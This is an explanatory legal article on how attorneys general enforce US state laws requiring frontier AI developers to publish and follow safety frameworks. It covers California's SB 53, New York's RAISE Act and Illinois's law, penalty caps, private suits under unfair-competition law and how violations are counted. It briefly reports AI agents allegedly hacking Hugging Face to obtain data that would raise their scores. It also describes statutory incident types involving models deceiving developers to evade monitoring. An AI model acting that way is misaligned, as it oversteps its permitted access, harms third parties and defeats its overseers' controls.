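# Attorney General Enforcement and Civil Penalties under Frontier AI Framework Laws

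## What the statutes require and who may sue

A frontier AI framework is a document in which a company that builds the most powerful AI models explains how it identifies and addresses catastrophic risks in those models. The leading developers began publishing these frameworks voluntarily. Between September 2025 and July 2026, California, New York and Illinois passed laws requiring large developers to write, publish and follow them. A developer that departs from its own framework can owe the state a penalty, and the state's attorney general decides whether to take the breach to court.

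California enacted the first of these laws, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The governor signed it on 29 September 2025, after final votes of 59 to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act take effect on 1 January 2027.

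*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Because companies hold much of the technical expertise, the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while giving public bodies the power to check. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank usually wary of regulation, also calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

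An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer and sues in the state's name. Voters elect the attorney general in all three of these states. A civil penalty is money that a court orders a lawbreaker to pay to the state. It requires no criminal conviction and does not compensate anyone harmed. An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. A private right of action is a statutory right for a private person or organisation to sue over a breach. American workers, for example, can sue an employer for unpaid overtime without waiting for the government to act. A legislature can prevent such suits by making one public officer the only possible plaintiff, which is called exclusive enforcement.

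### Whom the laws bind, and to what

The three statutes share most of their definitions, nearly word for word. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Whoever trains one is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the New York law does not cover companies that only use other firms' models or build applications on them.

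The Californian act, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

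A framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a model's capabilities dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights (the numerical parameters that make a model work) and the risks from using models inside the company. The Californian act only requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, and sets no thresholds and prescribes no safeguards. New York's wording is slightly more demanding, since the developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten topics. In both states, the strictness of the duty depends on what the developer chose to write, so a developer with a vague framework has fewer specific commitments to breach than one with a precise framework.

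The developer must review its framework every year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. No state official has to approve the original or the revision.

### California's penalty clause

SB 53 is enforced through one provision, California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. Subdivision (a) lists four kinds of breach and applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must also publish a basic report with each new model, report serious incidents and refrain from misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause does not cover them. New York and Illinois also limit their penalties to large developers.

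The first breach is a failure to publish or transmit a "compliant document". The rest of the act, in AGORA's text, defines these documents as the framework, the transparency report that accompanies each new or substantially modified model, and the summaries of internal-use risk that go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. Because the document must be compliant, a developer that publishes a framework but leaves out one of the ten topics has, on a natural reading, still committed the breach. A developer may redact documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security if it describes and justifies the redactions and keeps the full version for five years.

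A large developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk, or whether it is following its framework. An exception covers statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances.

The third breach is a failure to report a critical safety incident. The developer has 15 days from discovering one, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The act recognises four types of incident:

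- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

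Only the last can occur without anyone being harmed. If a model gets out of control and costs someone money but injures nobody, there may therefore be no duty to report it.

Finally, subdivision (a) penalises a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". Unlike the rule on false statements, this framework duty has no materiality requirement or good-faith exception. Read literally, it makes even an honest and trivial departure from the published document a violation, and the triviality affects only the amount of the penalty. It is unclear whether a court would read the duty so literally. The act defines the framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk but does not define compliance with one.

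The amount depends on the severity of the violation and may not exceed $1 million "per violation". The clause provides no minimum, no method for counting violations, and no period in which the developer can correct a breach before being sued.

Subdivision (b) provides that the penalty "shall be recovered in a civil action brought only by the Attorney General". District attorneys, city attorneys, customers, competitors and safety organisations therefore cannot seek it. But the subdivision restricts only who may recover this penalty, and section 5 of the act separately preserves rights and remedies under existing law. It is therefore open to argument whether others may sue under other statutes, above all California's Unfair Competition Law. Section 22757.15 also does not mention injunctions, so an attorney general who wanted a judge to order a developer to follow its framework would need authority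 from another source.

### New York's final text

In the final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, section 1427 lists the same four breaches as California's law, including a large developer's failure to comply with its own framework. The cap is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each subsequent one, again depending on severity. Early accounts of the Act may mislead readers about this penalty clause. The New York Law Journal (2025), writing around the time of the governor's signature, described suits against developers that fail to report as required or make false statements, but did not mention frameworks.

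Under section 1427 of New York's law, the attorney general "may" bring the action, but the section omits California's "only". Instead, the next subdivision expressly excludes private plaintiffs, providing that nothing in the article may be read as creating a private right of action. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes in its comparison of the three laws that California has no equivalent provision. New York's section 1424 preserves remedies under other law in nearly the same words as California's SB 53.

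The article does not provide for an injunction over a framework breach. An unusual defence clause leaves a developer free to argue that some other person or factor was responsible for the harm. That argument would be of little help to a developer accused of ignoring its own framework, because that breach can occur without harm to anyone.

New York has a second enforcer, with a much smaller remit. Every large developer must file a disclosure statement identifying its owners and contact persons with a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator, and must pay a share of that office's costs. If a developer fails to file, or files false information, the office can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing, without going to court. It cannot use this power against breaches of the framework. The office can also make rules, and it receives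 the incident reports, but the act requires it only to "consider" passing them to the attorney general.

### Illinois adds an auditor

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. Its penalty clause, section 25, combines features of the California and New York laws. It sets the same caps as New York and requires that an action be "brought exclusively by the Attorney General", which matches California's "only". A separate subsection denies any private right of action, as in New York. Penalties go into the Attorney General Court Ordered and Voluntary Compliance Payment Projects Fund.

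Illinois alone requires an independent audit, and failure to have one is a fifth breach. A large developer must hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer if that is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls this the most significant difference among the three statutes. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the framework section of the act, describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The attorney general receives a redacted copy. Since the audited section includes the duty to comply with the framework, the attorney general should receive a yearly outside opinion on the same question a suit would raise.

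The act takes effect in January 2027, but the duty to write and follow a framework does not begin until January 2028.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (AI Safety Measures Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Breaches that carry the penalty | Missing or deficient document; false statement; unreported incident; departure from own framework | The same four | The same four, plus failure to have an annual audit |
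| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | As in New York |
| Plaintiff | "Only" the Attorney General | The attorney general "may" sue | "Exclusively" the Attorney General |
| Private right of action | No express bar | Express bar | Express bar |
| Injunction for a framework breach | None in the act | None in the act | None in the act |
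| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services | 72 hours, to the Department of Financial Services office | 72 hours, to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Penalty that an agency can impose itself | None | $1,000 a day over disclosure statements | $1,000 a day over disclosure statements |

### How legislators bargained over enforcement

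These clauses are scaled-back versions of more ambitious proposals. California's first attempt, Senate Bill 1047, also relied on the attorney general but would have given the office much stronger powers. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model with $100 million of training compute, a first violation could have cost up to $10 million. The attorney general could also have sought damages and injunctions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, proposed the transparency provisions of SB 53 in July 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that the new proposal, like the RAISE bill, departed from some of the most controversial parts of SB 1047, such as developer liability.

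New York's legislature had passed RAISE the month before in a much tougher form. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the bill required developers to put in place safeguards against unreasonable risk of critical harm and gave the attorney general access to the unredacted safety protocol on request. Penalties were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul wanted a weaker law, so before signing the bill she negotiated a "chapter amendment", a follow-up law that rewrites a bill the governor has just signed. She signed the bill on 19 December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

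The amendment cut both caps by 90%, to $1 million and $3 million, and adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. The New York Law Journal, which called the resulting stakes "modest", reported that the governor had pushed the amounts down herself.

Under the final deal in New York, developers' safety and security reports go to the Department of Financial Services office instead of the attorney general, the only office that can sue for the main penalty, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York also lost an audit requirement, and attributes the loss to months of negotiation under heavy industry influence. Illinois kept its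 audit requirement despite a fierce lobbying campaign.

Congress could still override these state laws, but by early December 2026 it had enacted neither the House nor the Senate draft bill on AI. The House draft would bar state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the Senate draft as overriding state AI laws. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) notes that any bill in the Congress that convenes in January 2027 could also face a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation.

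### The whistleblower's claim

SB 53 does give one group of employees a claim of their own. It adds section 1107.1 to California's Labor Code, which forbids a frontier developer of any size to silence or retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports certain dangers. The term includes only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other staff must rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which the act leaves intact.

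The protection applies to reports to the Attorney General, to a federal authority, or, within the company, to a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. Reports to journalists are not listed. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53's transparency chapter.

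The section's procedure favours the employee, according to the text in AGORA. She has to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that her report contributed to the dismissal or other reprisal. The developer must then show by clear and convincing evidence, a considerably higher standard, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can award a successful plaintiff her attorney's fees. It can also grant an injunction while the case is pending, but must first consider the chilling effect on her colleagues, and it cannot suspend the order merely because the company appeals. SB 53 includes this injunction clause for retaliation but has none in section 22757.15, which suggests that the omission was deliberate.

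Illinois prohibits the same kind of retaliation and extends its general Whistleblower Act to cover reports under its new act. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

The California claim compensates an employee for retaliation by the company, but she cannot use it to collect the penalty for a broken framework. Failing to follow the framework violates the transparency chapter, so an engineer dismissed for reporting that her employer had skipped a promised test would need to show reasonable cause for believing that the framework required the test. The court would have to read the framework to decide that, but it would not have to rule on whether the company had broken it. The attorney general would have no say in whether the case went ahead.

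## What "only by the Attorney General" excludes

Dismissed engineers are not the only people who might want to bring a framework before a judge. A company that a developer's AI agents have hacked might want to, and so might a customer or a safety group. Whether they can depends on how much the word "only" excludes in California's penalty clause. A court could read it in three ways:

- The penalty-only reading: nobody else may seek SB 53's civil penalty, but others may rely on a breach of SB 53 when they seek a different remedy under a different law.
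- The whole-statute reading: nobody else may bring any claim that rests on a breach of SB 53, whatever the remedy.
- The same-facts reading: nobody else may sue over the events behind a breach, even under a law that has nothing to do with frameworks.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run hacking tests on a sealed network, but skips that precaution, and one of its agents breaks into a company's servers. On the penalty-only reading, the company can seek an injunction on the ground that skipping the precaution was unlawful. On the whole-statute reading, it must sue under another law, such as the state's computer crime statute. On the same-facts reading, it has no case at all.

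The same-facts reading has almost no support. The California Legislature restricted who may recover "a civil penalty described in this section", and section 5 preserves existing remedies, including a hacked company's claim under the computer crime statute. The serious dispute is between the other two readings, and it depends on a much older law.

### Borrowing a breach

California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), Business and Professions Code section 17200 and following, prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice". In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the California Supreme Court explained that "unlawful" lets a plaintiff borrow violations of other laws. The plaintiff proves that a business broke another statute, and the UCL provides the claim and the remedy.

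The argument for borrowing SB 53 is that a developer that departs from its framework breaks a statute, which the UCL treats as an unlawful practice. SB 53 gives private plaintiffs no claim of their own, but the UCL does not require one. On this reading, the legislature could have barred such UCL claims but did not, because "only" in SB 53 applies just to the penalty. A developer can object to each of these steps.

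SB 53 makes following the framework a statutory duty, even though the developer chose the framework's content. The developer can first object that a framework is a company document, not a law, and that courts have held that a breach of contract is not in itself an unlawful practice under the UCL. But because the legislature imposed the duty to follow the framework, the case for borrowing looks sound in this respect.

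The next objection is that the statute creates no private right of action. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), a company sued a supermarket chain for selling cigarettes to minors. The criminal statute against such sales gave private plaintiffs no claim, but the California Supreme Court let the UCL case proceed. It did the same in *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), where customers accused a bank of raising fees without the notice required by the federal Truth in Savings Act. Congress had repealed that act's private right of action but kept a clause preserving consistent state laws. The court reasoned that a UCL plaintiff does not enforce the borrowed statute, but only uses it to define what is unlawful. A developer would reply that neither statute used a word like "only" to name a single plaintiff. That distinction is fair, but *Rose* also helps the UCL plaintiff because SB 53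 has a preserving clause too.

Everyone agrees that a legislature can prevent borrowing, but not on how plainly it must do so. In *Moradi-Shalal v. Fireman's Fund* (1988), a woman injured in a car accident sued the other driver's insurer under the state's unfair insurance practices act for dragging out her settlement. The California Supreme Court held that the act gave her no private claim. *Zhang v. Superior Court* (2013) confirmed that a plaintiff cannot avoid that holding by pleading a breach of the insurance act under the UCL. The policyholder in *Zhang* could proceed only because she also alleged false advertising and bad faith, which were wrongful even without the insurance act.

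These insurance cases are the developer's best authority because the court inferred a bar on UCL suits from the insurance act's structure and history, even though no sentence in the act forbids them. In *Loeffler v. Target* (2014), the court drew a similar inference from the tax code and stopped shoppers from using the UCL to challenge sales tax on takeaway coffee. A developer might argue that if judges could find a bar in those statutes, they can certainly find one in "only by the Attorney General". But section 17205 of the UCL makes its remedies cumulative with those of all other state laws "unless otherwise expressly provided".

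The developer's remaining argument is about the purpose of SB 53's wording. It is that the legislature chose a single enforcer, and that this choice means little if anyone who has lost a few dollars can sue over the same breach. But "only" still has some effect under the penalty-only reading, because it reserves SB 53's penalty for the attorney general, and no private plaintiff can get anything comparable under the UCL.

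Other California statutes bar private claims more clearly than SB 53 does. The California Consumer Privacy Act lets consumers sue over certain data breaches, but provides that nothing in it may serve as "the basis for a private right of action under any other law". SB 53 has no such sentence. The California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022, a law on children's privacy, is closer to SB 53 because it allows recovery of its penalties "only" in an action by the attorney general. Yet it also has a separate sentence against private claims under any other law. If "only" were enough to bar those claims, the legislature would not have needed the second sentence. The Transparency in Supply Chains Act of 2010, which like SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law, makes a suit by the attorney general the "exclusive remedy" for a violation. SB 53 is narrower because it limits who may recover one remedy.

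The penalty-only reading is therefore stronger, although the insurance cases leave some doubt. No appellate court had interpreted the clause by early December 2026.

### What a private plaintiff must have lost

Even if borrowing is possible, most people cannot do it. Until 2004 anyone could bring a UCL case on behalf of the public, and the plaintiff in *Stop Youth Addiction* did not have to show any loss. Voters changed this with Proposition 64, which requires a private plaintiff to have suffered an injury and "lost money or property as a result of" the unlawful practice. Fear of a catastrophe, even if well founded, does not meet this requirement, but a small financial loss can. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), the California Supreme Court accepted the claim of shoppers who said they had bought locksets only because of a false "Made in U.S.A." label.

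The remedies are also narrow. A court can grant an injunction and order restitution, the return of what the defendant took from the plaintiff, but it cannot award damages. In *Korea Supply v. Lockheed Martin* (2003), a company lost a commission of more than $30 million when a competing bidder won a contract. It could not recover the commission under the UCL because the money had never belonged to it. Civil penalties under the UCL go only to public plaintiffs. A private plaintiff who wins an important public benefit may recover legal fees under a separate statute, which matters to a nonprofit with no money at stake.

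The penalty clause does not provide for an injunction, even for the attorney general. Under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), however, either the attorney general or a private plaintiff could ask for one by basing a claim on a framework breach.

### Five possible plaintiffs

The hacked company can most easily show a loss, since it has paid people to investigate and repair the damage. It must also show that the broken promise caused the break-in, which could be difficult if the framework's wording is vague. But it has little reason to base a claim on SB 53, because California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (Penal Code section 502) lets the owner of a hacked system sue for damages and an injunction.

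A developer might say that it spent money on safety testing while a competitor skipped the tests in its own framework, released its model sooner and took customers. California courts have accepted lost business as a loss of money. Under *Korea Supply*, however, the developer could not recover its lost profits. It could get an injunction, but it would have to prove that customers left because of the earlier release, and they may have left for many other reasons.

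A paying user can point to her subscription fee as a loss. If she claims the developer misled her about following its framework, she must also have relied on the developer's statement, as the *Kwikset* shoppers relied on the label. Few subscribers read a framework before they pay, but one who did might get part of the price back. A user of a free product would need some other loss.

An advocacy group usually loses nothing directly, but it may have spent staff time on the problem. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the association's staff had spent 200 to 250 hours helping doctors respond to an insurer's policy. The California Supreme Court held that such spending can count as a loss if it serves a mission the group already had and is separate from the cost of the lawsuit. In 2024, the US Supreme Court took a stricter view of diverted resources for federal courts, which gives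 these groups a reason to prefer state court.

District attorneys, and the city attorneys of the largest cities, can sue under the UCL without having lost anything. They sue in the name of the people and can seek injunctions, restitution and the UCL's own civil penalties. In *Abbott Laboratories v. Superior Court* (2020), the California Supreme Court held that a district attorney may seek relief for violations outside his own county. On the penalty-only reading, then, a single district attorney could bring a statewide case over a developer's failure to follow its framework. The developer's argument from purpose is most persuasive here, because a second public official would be collecting penalties for the breach that SB 53 assigns to the attorney general. Still, in *People v. McKale* (1979), the same court let a district attorney use the UCL against a mobile-home park even though the statute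 he relied on had its own enforcement scheme.

| Plaintiff | Penalty-only reading | Whole-statute reading | Same-facts reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacked company | UCL injunction for the framework breach, plus damages under the computer crime law | Damages and an injunction under the computer crime law | No claim |
| Rival | UCL injunction | Claim only if the developer broke another law, for example on false advertising | No claim |
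| Paying user | UCL injunction and perhaps some money back | The same, but only for deception or another breach outside SB 53 | No claim |
| Advocacy group | UCL injunction | UCL injunction, but only for a breach outside SB 53 | No claim |
| District attorney | UCL injunction, restitution and UCL penalties | The same, but only for a breach outside SB 53 | No claim |

### The two nonprofit suits of 2026

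Two groups of nonprofits have already used the UCL against frontier developers. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. The case concerns a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that, according to the complaint, about 700 OpenAI agents took part during hacking tests that the company ran without its usual safety classifiers. The agents were looking for data that would improve their scores.

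LASST bases its UCL claim on an alleged violation of section 502, the computer crime statute. Only the owner or lessee of the hacked system or data can sue under section 502 itself, and LASST is neither, so it needs the UCL to sue. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the group sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, had not acted, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The complaint also relies on a California law, in force since January 2026, that prevents a developer from arguing in its defence that its AI caused the harm autonomously.

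LASST claims that it lost staff time. According to the complaint, as quoted in Bot Mutiny, its employees "diverted dozens of hours of work" to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the attack, and gave three briefings. This is far less than the medical association's 200 hours or more, but the *Aetna* decision set no minimum. OpenAI has a better argument if it can show that LASST would have briefed people about dangerous AI anyway, or that the work was preparation for the lawsuit.

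LASST is seeking an injunction, not damages. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the injunction would prohibit "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation, and unfair business practices more generally. OpenAI called the attack a serious incident and the suit "completely without merit". *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state brought its own case in November.

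The second nonprofit suit is far more ambitious. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in the same court. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* lists Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, first among the groups' counsel, who also include Whitmer and LASST. *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (Dino, 2026) reports that the groups ask the court to prohibit the companies from developing or deploying additional AI models. The groups claim a loss similar to LASST's, saying that advances in AI forced them to move resources away from planned work.

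Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively;
- trying to build AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence;
- putting advanced models into use despite a risk of catastrophe;
- putting into use models that break into other people's computers;
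- putting into use models that could slip out of the company's control.

The complaint also alleges that this conduct is a public nuisance, an old legal wrong covering serious interference with a community's health or use of property. As of 13 November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling, and no defendant had filed a response.

Neither suit appears to test whether a private plaintiff can borrow SB 53. The accounts by Lotz, Constantin and Bot Mutiny say LASST's case rests on the hacking law and on unfairness, and do not mention SB 53. None of the five practices in the November complaint is a failure to follow a published framework. The plaintiffs had good reason not to rely on SB 53. It does not prohibit hacking or the development of dangerous models, so a borrowed framework claim would at most support an order requiring a developer to follow its framework, not a halt to development.

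The companies could instead raise SB 53 as a defence in the November case. Under *Cel-Tech*, a plaintiff cannot use the UCL against conduct that the legislature has clearly permitted, and the companies could argue that the legislature permitted frontier development by regulating it. That argument looks weak, since *Cel-Tech* also held that failing to prohibit something is not the same as permitting it. A bigger danger for the nonprofits is that California courts can decline to grant UCL injunctions that would require a judge to settle complex economic policy, such as whether five companies may build more AI models. A narrow order against hacking is much easier for a judge to write and supervise.

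The rulings on standing in these cases may still affect future framework suits. If a court accepts dozens of hours of briefings as a loss, many safety groups could meet the same test after a framework breach. If it does not, the penalty-only reading would be of little practical use to advocacy groups.

### New York's narrower route

Private plaintiffs have fewer options in New York. They face the RAISE Act's express bar, and the state has no general statute like the UCL that turns any unlawful business practice into a claim. The nearest equivalent is section 349 of the General Business Law, which prohibits deceptive business practices. Unlike the UCL, it lets a successful plaintiff recover actual damages or $50, whichever is greater.

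New York widened section 349 in 2025 to cover unfair and abusive practices, but a chapter amendment reserved those claims for the attorney general. Private plaintiffs may sue only over a "deceptive act or deceptive practice", as Hinshaw's *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment* (2026) explains. The chapter amendment also kept the courts' requirement that the conduct be aimed at consumers. Governor Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, the same day as the RAISE amendment.

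A breach of the RAISE Act is not automatically deceptive. In *Schlessinger v. Valspar* (2013), New York's highest court held that breaking a consumer statute with no private right of action did not by itself give customers a claim under section 349. A New York subscriber would therefore need to have been injured by a misleading statement, such as an advertisement claiming that the developer follows its framework when it does not. If the developer had skipped a test but told consumers nothing about testing, she would probably have no case.

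The attorney general has more options. The RAISE Act does not provide for injunctions, but the office could seek one under section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law, which covers repeated or persistent illegality in business. Before suing under section 349, Hinshaw notes, the attorney general must normally give the company ten calendar days to explain why it should not be sued.

### The framework as evidence

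Plaintiffs can also use a framework without claiming that a breach of it is unlawful. In a negligence case, an injured person must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, and the framework may show which risks the developer knew about and which precautions it considered practical. The California Supreme Court held in *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968) that an organisation's own safety rules are admissible evidence of what due care requires, though they do not settle the matter. Section 669 of the state's Evidence Code goes further and presumes negligence where a breach of a statute caused the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent, but a developer would contest its use with SB 53. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes counts of negligence and "negligent undertaking", a claim that someone took on the task of protecting others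 and did it carelessly. A published promise to test for a danger could help to prove such an undertaking. However, most of the private injury suits described in Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) concern harm to individual users, and frameworks about catastrophic risk are less relevant to those. If a listed company told investors that it was following its framework when it knew otherwise, and the share price fell when the truth came out, shareholders could sue for securities fraud. If the false statement was in the registration document for a public share offering, federal law does not require buyers to prove that the company intended to mislead them. In either case, the judge might have to decide whether the company had followed its framework, and the attorney general would not need to be involved.

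## How large the penalties are and whether they deter

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that an outside laboratory will finish testing every new model for dangerous capabilities before release. The developer then releases two models on the same day, 20 days before the laboratory finishes. The models harm nobody and later pass the test. California caps the penalty for breaking the promise at $1 million "per violation". A court could count a single violation, which would cap the penalty at $1 million, or one violation per model per day, which would cap it at $40 million. Even $40 million may be little more than the developer earned by releasing early.

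### What a penalty cannot do

A court can order a company to pay civil penalties, damages or restitution, to surrender its profits from a breach (disgorgement), to comply with an injunction, or to pay a criminal fine after a conviction. Of these, only an injunction, which a court can enforce by punishing contempt, could make the developer withdraw the two models until the laboratory has finished testing them. SB 53 provides only for the civil penalty, so under that law alone the developer could pay and keep selling the untested models. It could also publish a revised framework without the promise to test, and then owe nothing for releasing later models untested.

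The attorney general probably could not obtain an injunction in addition to SB 53's penalty. Section 3369 of California's Civil Code bars courts from issuing injunctions to enforce a penalty, except against a nuisance or where another law allows it. Section 17202 of California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) allows it in cases of unfair competition, as the court noted in *People v. E.W.A.P., Inc.* (1980). The bill-tracking service LegiPlex lists injunctive relief among the consequences of violating New York's 2025 RAISE bill, but the final act does not provide for it.

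An injunction without a penalty is a weak deterrent. California added civil penalties to its false advertising law in 1965, although prosecutors could already get injunctions. The reason, according to a lawyers' guide quoted in a footnote to the Supreme Court of California's *People v. Superior Court* (1973), was that under an injunction alone the "guilty party keeps his gains".

Attorneys general therefore ask for several remedies at once when they can. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 under the UCL and public nuisance law. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that he wants $2,500 for each UCL violation by each of the two defendants, restitution, the profits from the alleged violations, and binding orders to stop them. The law firm Steptoe says public prosecutors recently gained the power to claim profits.

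### Counting violations

The UCL and the false advertising law also set their penalties per violation without defining "violation." California's courts have had to define it case by case and have not settled on a single unit for counting violations.

The 1973 case, known as *Jayhill*, concerned encyclopedias sold door to door. The attorney general alleged that Jayhill's sales pitch contained at least 25 false statements. He sought a $2,500 penalty for each statement, or $62,500 for every customer who heard the pitch. The court thought the legislature could not have intended so large a penalty for one customer. It held that the number of violations depends on how many people the seller misled, regardless of how many false statements each person heard.

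That rule is hard to apply to an advertisement, because nobody knows exactly who read it. In *People v. Superior Court (Olson)* (1979), an estate agent placed a misleading advertisement in newspapers. Prosecutors wanted to count violations by circulation, which for the *Los Angeles Times* alone could have meant a penalty of more than $2.5 billion. The Court of Appeal rejected both that method and the trial judge's rule of one violation per edition. It counted at least one violation for each publication, plus one for each person who read the advertisement or responded to it. It reasoned that this count bears a reasonable relation to what the advertiser gained or could have gained.

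*People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022) took this reasoning further. The company's subsidiary Ethicon had sold pelvic mesh implants with instructions and marketing that concealed serious complications. The Court of Appeal upheld one violation for each misleading set of instructions or marketing communication, rejecting Ethicon's proposals to count days or to tie the count to how many patients needed another operation. Ethicon had aimed these materials at doctors and patients who were likely to use the product, so each gave it an opportunity for gain. The court struck out about $42 million in penalties for sales visits, sponsored meals and health fairs because the state had not proved what Ethicon's staff said at them.

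Other judges have counted violations differently. In a 2024 case against Ashford University, the Court of Appeal accepted counting each misleading sales call, even when the same person had received several, according to the law firm Severson & Werson. In a case about misleading price comparisons by the retailer Overstock, the trial judge counted days, setting penalties of $3,500 a day for the first two and a half years and $2,000 a day for the next five, according to LexBlog. Overstock faced an injunction and $6,828,000 in penalties, which the Court of Appeal upheld in *People v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2017).

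A skipped test has no audience, so violations can't be counted by the number of people reached. The developer would prefer to count one violation because it broke one promise in its framework. The attorney general could answer that the developer broke that promise twice, once with each model, and that each release was a separate opportunity for gain. That is close to the reasoning in *Olson* and *Johnson & Johnson*. A more ambitious attorney general could count every day on which the developer offered an untested model, which gives 20 violations, or 40 if each model counts separately.

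Counting violations by day has two weaknesses. First, the framework promised a test before release, so the developer arguably broke that promise only once, on the day of release. Second, legislatures use plainer words when they want a daily penalty. FindLaw's *California Code, Health and Safety Code* reproduces a provision that allows up to $5,000 "for each day of violation". In New York, the RAISE Act itself sets a daily penalty for an unfiled disclosure statement, as Morrison Foerster notes. Courts normally infer that lawmakers who use different words in related provisions mean different things. A count by model therefore looks the most likely in both states.

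New York caps the penalty for each "subsequent violation" at $3 million, but *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* does not define that term. If the violation involving the second model counts as subsequent, the maximum for the two models is $4 million. The developer could argue that a violation is subsequent only if it comes after a court has penalised an earlier one. Under that reading, because the developer released both models on the same day, each would be a first violation and the maximum would be $2 million.

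The table uses the reading more favourable to the state and assumes the release happens after New York's law takes effect in January 2027.

| Unit | Violations | Maximum under SB 53 | Maximum under the RAISE Act | Maximum under the UCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $2,500 |
| Model | 2 | $2 million | $4 million | $5,000 |
| Day | 20 | $20 million | $58 million | $50,000 |
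| Model and day | 40 | $40 million | $118 million | $100,000 |

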